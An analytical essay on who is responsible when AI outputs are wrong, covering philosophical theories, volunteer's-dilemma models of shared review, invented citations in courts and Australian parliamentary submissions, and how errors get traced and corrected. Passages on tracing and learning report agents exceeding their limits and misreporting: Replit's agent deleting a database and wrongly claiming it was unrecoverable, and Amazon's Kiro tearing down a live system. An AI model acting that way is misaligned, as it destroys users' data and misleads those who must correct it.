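Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises his reasoning: if we can trace a machine's action to a human, that human is responsible; if we cannot, and the machine cannot properly be blamed, then the demand to hold someone responsible was mistaken, and there is no gap. Tigard also stresses that responsibility takes several forms. Pet owners, for example, often have to answer for damage they could neither foresee nor directly control.

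The example of pets is persuasive because it shows that people already assign responsibility to those who lack full control. The other half of the argument is weaker, because a patient who has suffered an error that would be negligent in a human doctor may reasonably feel that something is missing, and telling her that her demand has no proper target doesn't help. Da Silva adds that recognising several forms of responsibility can create more gaps, since there may be someone to explain an error but no one to blame for it.

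Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed gap is one of two older problems. If only individuals can be responsible, it is the problem of many hands. If organisations themselves can be responsible, it is a question about collective agency. Da Silva takes an example from the literature in which a committee raises both problems without any AI. Three people must decide whether to cut pay to fund safety measures, and the cut requires a majority on each of three issues. Each member rejects a different issue, so all three oppose the cut, but every issue passes by two votes to one and the cut goes ahead. It is hard to say who is responsible unless the committee itself can be, because each member can truthfully say that they voted against a necessary condition for the cut.

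This account fits Deloitte's Australian report well. The firm answered for the errors even though no employee did so publicly. The account is harder to apply to a programmer who builds an opaque tool and uses it alone. No other person or organisation is involved, but Matthias would still say that she could not have predicted the tool's behaviour.

Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, neither deny gaps nor try to fill them. They regard a gap as what results when institutions manage diffusion badly. They use "diffusion" for a situation in which people could reasonably assign responsibility in several ways, which is different from a person feeling less responsible. Their example is a "digital tumour board", a neural network trained on doctors' past decisions that scores radiation, drug treatment and surgery for breast cancer patients. They distinguish three kinds of diffusion:

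| Kind of responsibility | What is unclear when the recommendation harms a patient |
|---|---|
| Causal | Whether the error came from the training data, the learning process, the software or the way the doctor used it |
| Moral | Whether it is fair to blame only a doctor who disagreed with the system but followed it because it had always been right |
| Legal | Whether the treating doctor, the head physician, the hospital or all of them must pay, which in Germany can depend on their contracts |

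Separating the three is useful because settling one may not settle the others. Engineers might trace a bad recommendation to unrepresentative training data, but a court would still have to decide who should have noticed. Bleher and Braun also point out that new technology can lead to a fairer distribution of responsibility than before. But a hospital could assign every task clearly and still face an error that none of its staff had the knowledge to foresee.

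### Could a gap be a good thing?

Most of these philosophers assume that a responsibility gap would be bad. Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome because they spare people from tragic choices, in which any option betrays a real obligation. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it wrongs one of them whatever she decides. She could tell herself that the choice was not really tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with it. All three responses have drawbacks, and handing the choice to another person only moves the burden. Handing it to a machine could relieve everyone of some of that burden, but only if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

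Munch and colleagues make a broader argument that doesn't depend on tragic choices. They imagine a government choosing between officials and an AI system to decide who receives financial aid. Both options are equally accurate, and both wrongly reject some applicants. When an official does so, the applicant loses money and the official becomes responsible for a wrong. They argue that this responsibility is bad for the official in itself, as well as because of the guilt and penalties that may follow. They ask you to imagine that your daughter has been in a fight and nobody will ever find out who started it. You would still hope it wasn't her. They conclude that sparing officials this responsibility is one reason for the government to prefer the AI system, although they accept that other reasons may outweigh it.

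Neither argument applies to a lawyer or an analyst, because looking up a reference involves no tragic choice and the wrong is easy to avoid. The argument about ventilators is more plausible, but someone has to decide how the machine ranks patients, so the choice may only be made earlier. The argument about financial aid depends on equal accuracy, which may not last if officials check their work partly because they are responsible for it. A rejected applicant also has an interest in hearing from someone who can explain the decision. In Australia's robodebt scheme, sparing officials the discomfort of responsibility would have done little to help the people who received unlawful demands.

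### Statements with no speaker

Chatbots may open a responsibility gap unrelated to control. When a lawyer tells a judge that a court decided something, she vouches for the claim. The judge may ask how she knows, and she should correct the claim if it turns out to be false. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, but its developer's terms disclaim the output, and no one vouches for it even though it looks like a person's word. This is close to Bertina and Shakeri's view of chatbot advice.

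This kind of gap would exist before any harm occurred, and even if the sentence were true. It would not arise with most other machines. A thermometer can be wrong, but people do not take its reading as a promise. A chatbot's answer has the grammar and confident tone of expert advice, which encourages readers to trust it as they would an expert.

The natural reply is that whoever adopts a text asserts what it says. A minister who reads out a speech is responsible for its claims even if an aide wrote every word. A lawyer asserts the contents of a brief by signing it, and an agency asserts the contents of guidance by putting its name on it. This explains why courts have had so little trouble deciding who is responsible for fabricated citations. It also means that the analyst who pasted in six references was vouching for studies she had never seen.

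In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying so. Critics object that a declaration cannot create responsibility from nothing. In his later work, Kiener answers that those involved were answerable all along. The declaration lets others hold one person to account without treating that person unfairly. Signing a document does something similar before any harm occurs, provided the signer has a real chance to read it.

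The reply fails if nobody adopts the text before it does harm. No doctor endorsed the reassurance that ChatGPT allegedly gave the man with the blood clot, and it would be odd to say that the man gave himself a medical assurance by believing it. This lack of a speaker is a problem mainly for people who consult a chatbot without a professional. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal solved a similar problem by treating the chatbot's answer as the airline's own statement. A court could perhaps also treat advice that a developer offers under its own brand as the developer's statement, regardless of its terms of use.

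### Why avoiding diffusion means letting one person decide

Two papers in computer science treat the question mathematically. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, represent a decision as a tree. At each branching point one agent makes a choice, knowing all the earlier choices, and each path ends in an outcome. They define three terms:

- An agent is *responsible* for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, that agent had a strategy that would have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did.
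- A procedure allows *diffusion* if at least two agents are responsible at the end of some path.
- An agent is a *dictator* at a given point if, from there, the agent can guarantee any of the possible outcomes.

They prove that any procedure without diffusion is an "elected dictatorship", in which every path passes through a point where some agent is a dictator. With only two agents, one must be a dictator from the start.

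The last agent on a path who has a real choice is responsible for the outcome, because he or she could have chosen a different one. An earlier agent who could have ruled out that outcome is responsible too, which makes responsibility diffuse. To prevent this, no earlier agent can be able to rule out any outcome. Every outcome must then still be open when the last agent chooses, so that agent can pick any of them alone. The earlier agents can at most influence who that last agent is. With two agents, this becomes a contest for the final say, and game theory shows that one side can always force a win in a contest of this type, so that side has control from the beginning.

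The converse of the theorem is false. Under the US Constitution, Congress, treated as a single agent, can always decide whether a bill becomes law because it can override a veto. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, each could have made the bill law, so both are responsible for its failure.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, add a definition of a gap. Their agents each act once, in a fixed order, and a rule γ specifies which results are acceptable. If v₁ to vₙ are the agents' choices, agent i could have prevented a violation if

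∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

An agent is responsible for a broken rule if, given what earlier agents had done, it had a choice that would have satisfied the rule whatever later agents did. There is a gap if the rule can be broken with no agent responsible, and diffusion if it can be broken with two or more responsible.

Both problems appear when a junior lawyer drafts a brief and a partner can veto it. Some American colonies made laws the same way, with an assembly that passed bills and a king who could reject them.

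| What happens | Outcome | Who could have guaranteed the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Junior withholds the draft | Not filed | Nobody |
| Junior submits it, partner vetoes it | Not filed | Partner |
| Junior submits it, partner approves it | Filed | Junior and partner |

If the lawyers file the brief with a fake case in it, both are responsible because either could have stopped it, so there is diffusion. If the brief is sound but the client misses a deadline because the junior withheld it, there is a gap, and no one is responsible. The junior could not have guaranteed a filing, because the partner might have vetoed it, and the partner had nothing to approve. This seems too generous to the junior, who plainly let the client down. Under the definition, people are responsible only if they could have guaranteed a better result, but ordinarily we also expect people to do their part.

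The two-agent theorem implies that the firm can remove the diffusion only by giving one lawyer complete control. It could let the junior file without review, or let the partner decide whether to file regardless of what the junior does. But both lawyers are responsible for the fake case because either could have stopped it, which is the purpose of having a second lawyer review the draft. Removing this kind of diffusion would also remove an independent check. Jiang and Naumov warn that diffusion often leads people to blame each other or wait for each other to act, but a firm might reduce these problems without giving up either lawyer's veto.

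Responsibility also depends on the order of decisions. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance contest that requires a man and a woman in matching costumes, and each picks one of three colours. If they choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match, so no one is responsible for a mismatch. If Ann chooses first, either man could match her, and both are responsible if neither does. If she chooses last, she alone is responsible for a mismatch. For the same reason, a firm can make responsibility clearer by giving the final check to someone who can correct the document as well as reject it.

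Finding such problems in a large organisation could be hard. Jiang and Naumov prove that testing for diffusion is Π₂-complete and testing for gaps is Π₃-complete. Problems in these classes have two and three alternating layers of "for every" and "there exists", and computer scientists believe that no fast general method can solve the complete ones. Testing that a procedure avoids both diffusion and gaps is only Π₂-complete, so it is easier in this sense than testing for gaps alone. These results apply to procedures described by a compact formula. A procedure with only two lawyers is small enough to check by writing out every path, as in the table.

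The models also leave out most of what troubled Matthias. They assume that each agent knows what the others have done and what each choice will lead to. This is roughly true of a law partner who can look up a case, but not of a doctor who cannot tell whether a sepsis warning is right. Under the models, the doctor is responsible because she could have prevented the harm by ignoring the tool, even if she had no reason to ignore it. The theorems cover only one part of what blame requires, the power to change the outcome.

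### What depends on the answer

If Matthias were right about most AI errors, there would be little point in looking for someone to blame. Society could give up the technology or spread its costs through taxes and insurance. Penalising the nearest professional would be unjust and would make that person what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

If too many people are responsible, the task is to decide who must answer first and to give someone the power to hold them to account. Most of the legal and government cases fit this description better than the view that no one is responsible. Judges easily identified lawyers who should have checked a citation, but penalised local counsel very differently for similar failures. In Newfoundland, consultants were known to have written the staffing plan, but no regulator oversaw them. These were failures to allocate and enforce responsibility, and a new theory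 of machine responsibility would not have prevented them.

Medicine is likely to produce more of the cases Matthias had in mind, because some recommendations are impossible to check in time. Even in those cases, a hospital or vendor can explain why it trusted the tool, and an insurer can compensate the patient without anyone proving fault. An institution that says nobody was responsible should first have to show that nobody could reasonably have checked the output or decided against using the tool.

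## How does diluted responsibility hinder the correction of errors?

When several people share responsibility for a document, each can leave its errors for someone else to correct. This can happen at every step of correction: finding the error, tracing its source, answering for it, repairing the damage and learning from it. Finding the error is the easiest step to analyse because game theorists have studied a problem with almost the same structure as a shared review.

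### Finding: a check that anyone could make

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) described a group in which one volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for everyone, but whoever volunteers has to give something up. If no one volunteers, the whole group loses the benefit, and he noted that diffusion of responsibility often produces this result.

Suppose several reviewers receive the hip-surgery guidance with its invented sixth reference. Looking up the references takes time, which a reviewer counts as a loss of 1. If nobody does it, the agency publishes the error and every reviewer's reputation suffers, which each counts as a loss of 5. Each reviewer would rather check than see the error published, but would most like a colleague to check.

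If the reviewers cannot coordinate and all reason alike, they cannot settle on always checking or on never checking. A reviewer whose colleagues always checked would have no reason to do so, and one whose colleagues never checked would have every reason. In the symmetric equilibrium they all check with the same probability, at which checking and skipping cost the same on average. Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer skips the check and *n* the number of reviewers. Skipping costs 5 only if the other *n* − 1 reviewers skip too, so

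5*q*ⁿ⁻¹ = 1

The chance that nobody checks is *q*ⁿ, or (1/5)^(n/(n−1)). If the reviewers instead split the loss of 5 equally, each stands to lose only 5/*n*, and the chance that nobody checks becomes (n/5)^(n/(n−1)).

| Reviewers | Each loses 5: one reviewer checks | Each loses 5: nobody checks | Loss of 5 split: one reviewer checks | Loss of 5 split: nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
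| 2 | 80% | 4% | 60% | 16% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 23% | 46% |
| 4 | 42% | 12% | 7% | 74% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 0% | 100% |

(The columns headed "one reviewer checks" give the chance for any particular reviewer.)

In the model, a single named checker who bears the whole loss always checks, because the effort of checking (1) is less than the loss (5). Adding reviewers makes failure more likely, by an amount that depends on what each stands to lose. American lawyers who sign the same filing are closer to each losing the full 5, since each signer has the full duty. Officials whose report bears only their department's name are closer to splitting the loss. With three reviewers, the chance of failure is 9% if each bears the full loss and 46% if they split it.

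Reviewers don't even benefit from holding back. When each stands to lose 5, each loses 1 on average, the same as if they always checked. They would do better overall if one particular person checked and the others didn't. This is also an equilibrium, but they can reach it only if they know who that person is. Diekmann found that the game has a definite rational solution only if the players can talk freely beforehand.

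The percentages depend on the assumptions that a check always finds the error and that reviewers decide without seeing what the others do. Reviewers are also assumed to face the same losses and care only about their own, so harm to patients doesn't enter the calculation. The last assumption is that every draft contains an error. If only one in ten did, each reviewer's loss from a missed error would have to be 50 to give the same results.

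Experiments support only half of the theory. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer, contrary to the theory. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people played the game once for money. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer when it cost €5 and 41% when it cost €8. All 16 groups of 15 or more had a volunteer, although the theory predicted that about half would have none at the lower cost and four-fifths would have none at the higher.

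One reason may be that some people like to be the one who helps. In the experiment in *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), participants could give up $1 or $4 to compensate an unlucky member of their group. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment, regardless of what the others might do. When helping cost $1, publicly naming the donor raised this share from 22% to 36%. But when only one person was able to help, 17–42% of participants refused. They lost nothing by refusing, so the result doesn't contradict the prediction about a named checker, but it suggests that naming a checker on a form achieves little if the checker faces no consequences for failing to check.

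These results suggest that small internal reviews are riskier than large public readerships, which may include somebody like Rudge who enjoys looking things up. But the public usually reads a document after others have begun to rely on it. Participants in the experiments also knew that their group needed a volunteer, whereas a reviewer may see nothing wrong with a draft.

A partial check can also mislead, as it did in a murder case in the Australian state of Victoria. CBS News' *Lawyer apologizes for fake quotes, fabricated judgments generated by AI* reports that the defence team looked up the first citations in its submissions, found them accurate and assumed that the others were too. The prosecutor received the submissions but didn't check them. The judge's associates discovered the problem when they could not find the cases, as happened with the six in Mississippi. The error delayed the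 verdict by a day. Like the Illinois reviewers, the lawyers had each seen the document, but the defence's partial check had given it an added reason to trust the rest.

### Invented studies before a parliament

Australian parliamentary committees invite citizens, organisations and experts to submit evidence on proposed laws and policies. On 1 September 2026, Guardian Australia reported that at least 39 of these submissions contained references that AI had apparently invented. Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026) gives the same figure.

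According to the Italian news agency AGI, four journalists used a computer program to extract the references from every submission to the current parliament and compare them with several academic databases. They then checked by hand the submissions in which a high share of references had no match. Some contained a few false citations, while others cited only works that didn't exist. The submissions came from people and organisations across the political spectrum, and some of the material had reached the committees' own reports. When the journalists contacted those responsible, many hadn't known that AI could make this kind of mistake. Others had known but hadn't noticed the errors.

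The figure of 39 is probably too low because the method could not detect AI-written text without references or, presumably, a submission with one false citation among many real ones. More than 100 submissions contained links with a tag that ChatGPT adds automatically. These tags indicate how many people had used ChatGPT, but a tagged link may lead to a good source.

One of the false references appeared in a submission from the organisation Drilldown Reports to an inquiry into domestic violence and suicide. It named Divna Haslam, a clinical psychologist at the University of Queensland, as an author and misrepresented her team's findings. Haslam called the reference disturbing because it looked real enough to convince a casual reader. Drilldown Reports said it had used AI in its research.

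Responsibility for checking such evidence is divided among authors, committee members and staff. The committee's chair said that its job was to accept submissions for what they are, but also to question them during the inquiry. Members might reasonably expect authors to know their own sources, while authors might expect a parliamentary committee to notice a false one. Officials knew about the problem before the Guardian's investigation. iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* reports that Senator Richard Colbeck asked whether the committees' staff had the capacity to check submissions after a joint committee published one with false AI-generated claims about a third party and had to withdraw it. Downie (2026) writes in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* that even a Senate inquiry into climate misinformation received submissions containing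 fake AI content.

Nobody has shown that a false reference changed an Australian law. Committees hear witnesses and read hundreds of documents, so one invented study may carry little weight. The more worrying finding is that 39 submissions got through a process in which authors, committee staff, members and opposing groups could all have checked them, and that only journalists with a purpose-built program caught them.

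### When a search confirms the error

Until recently, anyone could check a suspicious reference in seconds by searching for its title online, because a search would normally find a real study but not an invented one. The Guardian found that Google's AI summaries sometimes described a false reference as genuine, as happened with Haslam's. In some cases, both Google's summary and ChatGPT cited the submission that contained the false reference as their source for it. A reader could take this for independent confirmation, although both tools were repeating the original error.

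Because of this, a hurried reviewer may look up the reference and wrongly conclude that it exists, while a careful one has to open the journal's own page or a library catalogue, which takes longer. In the volunteer's dilemma, doubling the effort of a check from 1 to 2 raises the chance that none of three reviewers checks from 9% to 25%, even if each still loses 5 when nobody checks.

The wording of a question can also affect whether a language model points out an error. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how models respond to false statements in several languages. The models objected less often when a user asked for information than when the user asked them to verify the statement, and their objections were often mixed with agreement. They also challenged claims attributed to a textbook less than those attributed to a friend. The tests did not concern citations in particular, but if the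 pattern carries over, a committee member who asks what Haslam's study found is less likely to learn that it doesn't exist than one who asks whether it exists. Models may also challenge a reference in academic form less, as they did with claims attributed to a textbook.

In February 2025, a Google AI summary presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers, according to *New sources of inaccuracy?*. Search engines returned false pages before AI summaries existed, and the summaries are not always wrong. But a search for an invented title, which used to return nothing, can now return a fluent paragraph.

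Legal publishers have dealt with a similar problem more successfully. Judges who sanction lawyers for citing fake cases often quote those cases in their genuine opinions. When Judge Castel attached an invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling in *Mata*, the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first reproduced its full text. They also added links from its citations, which led to more fake cases. The UNC Law Library reports that within days they had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

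Westlaw now puts a note at the top of such opinions warning that they discuss unverified citations, and it disables the links. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a warning symbol and planned to let users jump to each suspect citation and read what was wrong with it. Both companies had occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation number. By 5 June, Lexis had marked 889 opinions and Westlaw 797.

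The warnings seem to work. Other courts have cited *Mata* nearly 300 times, but only one has cited *Varghese*, and that was to describe the danger of invented cases. Two companies control these databases and have customers who pay for accuracy, so it is clear who has to add the warnings. But the companies can mark only the fakes that a court has already noticed, so an undetected one would appear in an opinion without any warning.

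### Tracing: what disappears with the chat

Finding a false reference does not show where the error occurred. The error could have several origins, and each calls for a different remedy. To find out how the sixth study got into its guidance, the health agency needs the analyst's question, the model's answer, any searches the tool ran and the later versions of the draft.

| What the records show | What went wrong | Who could prevent a repeat |
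|---|---|---|
| The analyst asked only for studies in favour of fewer visits | The question invited a one-sided answer | The analyst and whoever trains the staff |
| The model invented the study without searching | The tool had no source to draw on | The vendor or the developer |
| The tool copied the reference from a document online | Somebody else's error spread | The vendor and the document's publisher |
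| The model gave a real study, which a formatting tool later altered | The final step corrupted a good reference | Whoever added that step to the process |

If the agency lacks the records, it cannot recreate them by asking the model again, because a model's answers vary and vendors update their models. Asking a system to explain itself is also unreliable. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that systems must log their actions as they happen, because a system that causes harm can also invent the explanation. They cite a 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database and then reported that it could not restore the data, which the customer recovered by hand.

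Shared responsibility makes it more likely that chat logs will be missing, since a log is mostly useful to people other than the analyst who could save it. The analyst gains little from saving the chat and may fear that it will count against them. The vendor may keep a copy without knowing that the agency needs it. This account of the incentives is plausible, but it doesn't rest on a measured effect.

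Failing to trace an error can also waste other people's time. In 2025 Frank Pangallo, a member of South Australia's parliament, gave officials a list of sources for his claims about a harmful algal bloom. According to a political opponent's speech in parliament, government scientists and other agencies searched extensively for papers that did not exist (Parliament of South Australia, 2025). The opponent said that Pangallo first blamed an administrative error, then his staff, and finally admitted that he had used AI to compile the list. Checking early on how he had made the list would have spared the scientists the search.

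Missing logs matter less in court, because a judge doesn't need to know what anyone typed into ChatGPT to establish that a cited case doesn't exist and that a particular lawyer signed the brief. That is enough to assign blame, but the firm still has to guess which part of its process to change. In the blood-thinner case, even assigning blame may depend on the log.

### Answering: who takes a false statement back?

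A person who gives wrong advice may later learn the truth and call to correct it, but a language model cannot do this once the conversation is over. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) explains this by distinguishing two ways facts can shape a model's output. The model inherits past corrections by learning from text that people have already checked and revised, but a new discovery can affect its output only through a live route, such as a search tool, a test or a human reviewer. If Haslam announces that she never wrote a paper, the news does not reach the chat that produced the reference or the submission that quoted it. Reynolds's paper is a conceptual analysis with proposals for testing it. Adding search to a model supplies one of the missing routes, but it helps only with later answers and does not correct those already in people's documents.

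Models can also leave a mistake uncorrected within the same conversation. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked three small models questions such as naming a politician born in New York City. They selected wrong answers that the model contradicted when questioned separately, for example by giving the politician's true birthplace, and then let the model continue writing after its answer. The models retracted at most about a quarter of these answers, and less than 2% in one test.

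The cause appears to be how a model represents its own answer. Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether it was treating a statement as true. This signal predicted retractions better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Shifting the signal towards "false" made the models retract over 70% of all their answers, while shifting it towards "true" made them retract almost none. So a model can hold the information needed to correct an answer without using it.

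Yang and Jia tested small models of a kind that developers have since surpassed. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering and often correct themselves as they go. More recent tests still find limits. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into models' written reasoning and let them continue. The models openly fixed the error in 27% of cases. In some of the others, they reached the right answer without mentioning the error, which doesn't help someone reading the reasoning to find out what went wrong.

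Errors also persist in medical conversations. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test based on real patients' questions, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 6.3% of the time after a correct one but 38.6% after a wrong one. The other four models were wrong 35–44% of the time after an earlier mistake. Part of this must be due to difficulty, since a patient who asks one hard question will probably ask another. Developers have also replaced these models. But patients have little reason to expect a chatbot to say that its earlier answers rested on a mistake.

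If a model won't retract a false statement, the duty to correct it has to fall on a person. In *Honest but Wrong*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) give the example of a legal assistant who relies on an outdated rule and tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, then learns that it is 15. The original statement was honest, and learning the truth doesn't turn it into a lie. They prove that a duty to be honest at the time of speaking therefore never requires the assistant to correct the statement. That requires a further duty, which they call persistent honesty, not to let someone go on believing what the speaker no longer believes.

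American lawyers already have a duty of this sort. Rule 3.3(a)(1) of the American Bar Association's model rules requires lawyers to correct any false statement of material fact or law they have made to a court. A lawyer who learns after filing that a citation is fake must therefore correct it, even if no one else has noticed.

Icard and colleagues also consider a version in which the assistant learns the true deadline after it has passed. Persistent honesty still requires a correction, but a theory that judges actions only by their consequences no longer does, because the client can't avoid the harm. This assumes that the missed deadline is the only harm. In practice, a late correction might still help the client ask the court for more time or sue for compensation, and might help the firm warn other clients who received the same advice.

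Their model has one speaker, who makes the statement and later discovers that it was false. In a long chain, the person who discovers the error is often not the one who made the statement. The agency made the claim about home visits, but the analyst may be the first to learn that the sixth study doesn't exist, perhaps after moving to another job. The analyst has no authority to correct the agency's guidance, and the agency doesn't know that it needs correcting. Both can therefore stay silent without letting anyone take their word for something they believe is false. A duty to retract works in court because the other side usually complains to the same lawyer who signed.

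Fear of blame can also discourage people from coming forward, because whoever first admits to a part in the error may take all the blame, especially if nobody can reconstruct what the others did. Judges partly offset this by being lenient with people who admit errors quickly, but the analyst has no such assurance.

### Repair: correcting the file but not its readers

Replacing the false reference in the published file protects future readers. But if the agency makes the change silently, people who relied on the old version won't know to look at it again. The local health service that halved its visits would have no reason to reopen a document it had already acted on. A silent replacement also hides the error from anyone studying how such mistakes happen. A note like Deloitte's, which left out the tools behind the false citations, helps them only slightly more.

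Telling earlier readers about a correction is another task that several people could do but nobody is clearly responsible for. The author may not know who used the document, and people who quoted it may not know that it has changed. By the time the Guardian investigated, false references had spread from submissions into committee reports and AI summaries. Correcting the submissions alone would not correct the reports or summaries.

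Sometimes the person who finds an error has no way to fix it. Drilldown Reports said it had found the false references in its submission, but the deadline for corrections had passed. Its spokesperson blamed a person's failure to upload the right document and called it "human error", not an AI error. It can be both, since the AI produced the false references and a person submitted them. Neither description explains why the committee would stop accepting corrections to evidence it was still going to use.

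Some false references don't need a public notice. If the agency had cited a real study with the wrong page number, writing to every reader would waste their time and lead them to ignore the next warning. Telling readers is most important when the reference supported a decision, as the hip-surgery study did.

### Learning: the errors nobody writes down

Institutions learn from the errors they know about, but staff fix many without telling anyone. A nurse might correct a dose in a draft discharge letter, or a paralegal might delete a citation to a case she can't find. Medsker and Virmani argue that this work is largely invisible and that the AI system gets credit for reliability that people supplied.

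Suppose a hospital's tool makes errors in 50 of every 1,000 patient summaries, and staff correct 45 of them without reporting it. Managers see five errors and conclude that the tool is 99.5% accurate. They then give staff less time to check, and staff catch only 25 of the 50. The number of errors that reach patients rises from five to 25, although the tool is no less accurate than before. The managers may well blame the staff for becoming careless.

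Medsker and Virmani offer an argument but no data, and unrecorded corrections are hard to count. Filling out a form for every deleted citation could take longer than the correction itself, which is a reason not to record them all. A hospital could learn most of what it needs by having staff log every correction for one week each quarter.

Whom an institution penalises also affects what it learns. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a fault in a billing service, but it deleted and rebuilt the system that customers were using, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that this explanation treats the agent's decision as beyond question. They add that Amazon's rule requiring two people to approve changes had never covered AI agents. Narrowing an engineer's permissions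 is a real improvement, but Amazon's explanation drew attention to the user's settings and away from the design of an agent that could take such a step without asking.

A lawyer likewise learns from a court sanction, but the vendor of the research tool may never hear about it. Only the vendor can stop the tool from citing cases that it has not found in a database.

### Do sanctions deter?

Charlotin's count of court cases has kept rising since *Mata*, and it is tempting to conclude that sanctions don't work. The count is the product of several quantities:

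reported cases = AI-assisted filings × share with false material × share that someone catches × share that a court writes about

Sanctions are meant to reduce the share of filings that contain false material. If that share fell by a third while the number of AI-assisted filings doubled, the number of filings with false material would still rise by a third.

The total is also a poor test because it includes cases from many people who probably don't know about the penalties. The UNC Law Library reports that about 60% of the American cases in June 2026 came from people representing themselves. Most of them will never read a ruling about a sanctioned lawyer. A penalty can deter only people who know about it and about the mistake it punishes, and many of the people behind the Australian submissions didn't know that AI could invent a study.

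Feldman and Wilson both filed more false citations after judges had confronted them about earlier ones, which is some direct evidence that warnings can fail. But they became notorious because they reoffended, and lawyers who changed their habits after a warning don't appear in any database, so these two cases don't show how often warnings fail. Reminding professionals that they are accountable may also achieve little, as it did with the pilots in the flight simulator.

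A better test would compare courts that began imposing sanctions at different times, checking a random sample of filings in each from before and after the sanctions began. Until someone does this, rising counts can't show whether sanctions work. Fines may make most lawyers more careful while the growing use of AI hides the effect.

### Will better models solve the problem?

How often current tools make mistakes depends heavily on the task. In the tests by Topaz and colleagues, models released in 2026 still invented medical references in about a third of their responses when they could not search the web. Doctors rated nearly all the responses from OpenAI's hospital product safe, but that result comes from OpenAI, which sells the product, and it measures safety rather than invented references. Public error rates for the legal research tools that lawyers use now are hard to find.

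Fewer errors should mean less harm, but they also give people less reason to check. The volunteer's dilemma shows how far this could go. Suppose two reviewers each lose 1 by checking a draft and 50 if an error gets through.

| Drafts that contain an error | Chance that neither reviewer checks | Drafts published with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 100% | 2% |
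| 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.4% | 100% | 0.4% |

When the model's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the number of published errors doubles, because reviewers reduce their checking faster than the model improves. At 2%, the expected loss is no greater than the cost of a check, so they stop checking. Further improvements then reduce published errors, but readers are better off than at the start only once the model's error rate falls below 0.4%. A single checker who bears the loss would catch every error until the rate fell to 2%.

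The table illustrates a danger and is not a forecast, because real reviewers don't know the error rate this precisely and the experiments found that people volunteer more than the theory predicts. It also assumes that checking always takes the same effort, but that can change. Software can already test in seconds whether a reference exists, and when a check takes almost no effort, reviewers gain little by leaving it to someone else.

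That solves the easiest part of the problem. Lexis plans to show its users categories of error that include a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real citation, a fictional quotation from a real case, and a fictional holding, meaning a decision the real court never made. A program can catch the first two by checking a database and the third by searching the text of the case, but someone has to read and understand the case to recognise a false holding. If better tools eliminate the invented cases first, most of the remaining errors will have real citations, and a reviewer who only confirms that the source exists will miss them.

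## Which arrangements keep errors correctable?

A lawyer who expects a fine for citing an invented case has a reason to check before filing, but also a reason to keep quiet after discovering the mistake later. Sanctions may therefore prevent some errors while making the rest harder to find. Some reformers want to keep the sanctions and clarify the duty to check. Others would protect people who report their own mistakes, as in aviation.

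### Does correction need someone to blame?

The argument for individual sanctions is strongest when an error is easy to avoid. Looking up a legal case takes minutes, so even a modest fine should make checking worthwhile. Penalizing a named person also makes clear whose job it is to check.

Most of the evidence on deterrence comes from medicine, and it is mixed. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between a higher risk of being sued and better care. But *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable complications in hospitals became more common after five American states capped damages. In law, recorded fines total just over $1.15 million, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. That averages about $1,000 for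 each of the 1,100 American cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026, so lawyers probably fear the publicity more than the fine.

Fear can also lead people to hide the cause of an error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal prosecutor who filed a document with fabricated quotations. When the court demanded an explanation, he said he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention that he had used AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. If the court had believed him, it would not have learned that AI was involved.

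Aviation adopted protected reporting after a crash that an earlier report might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

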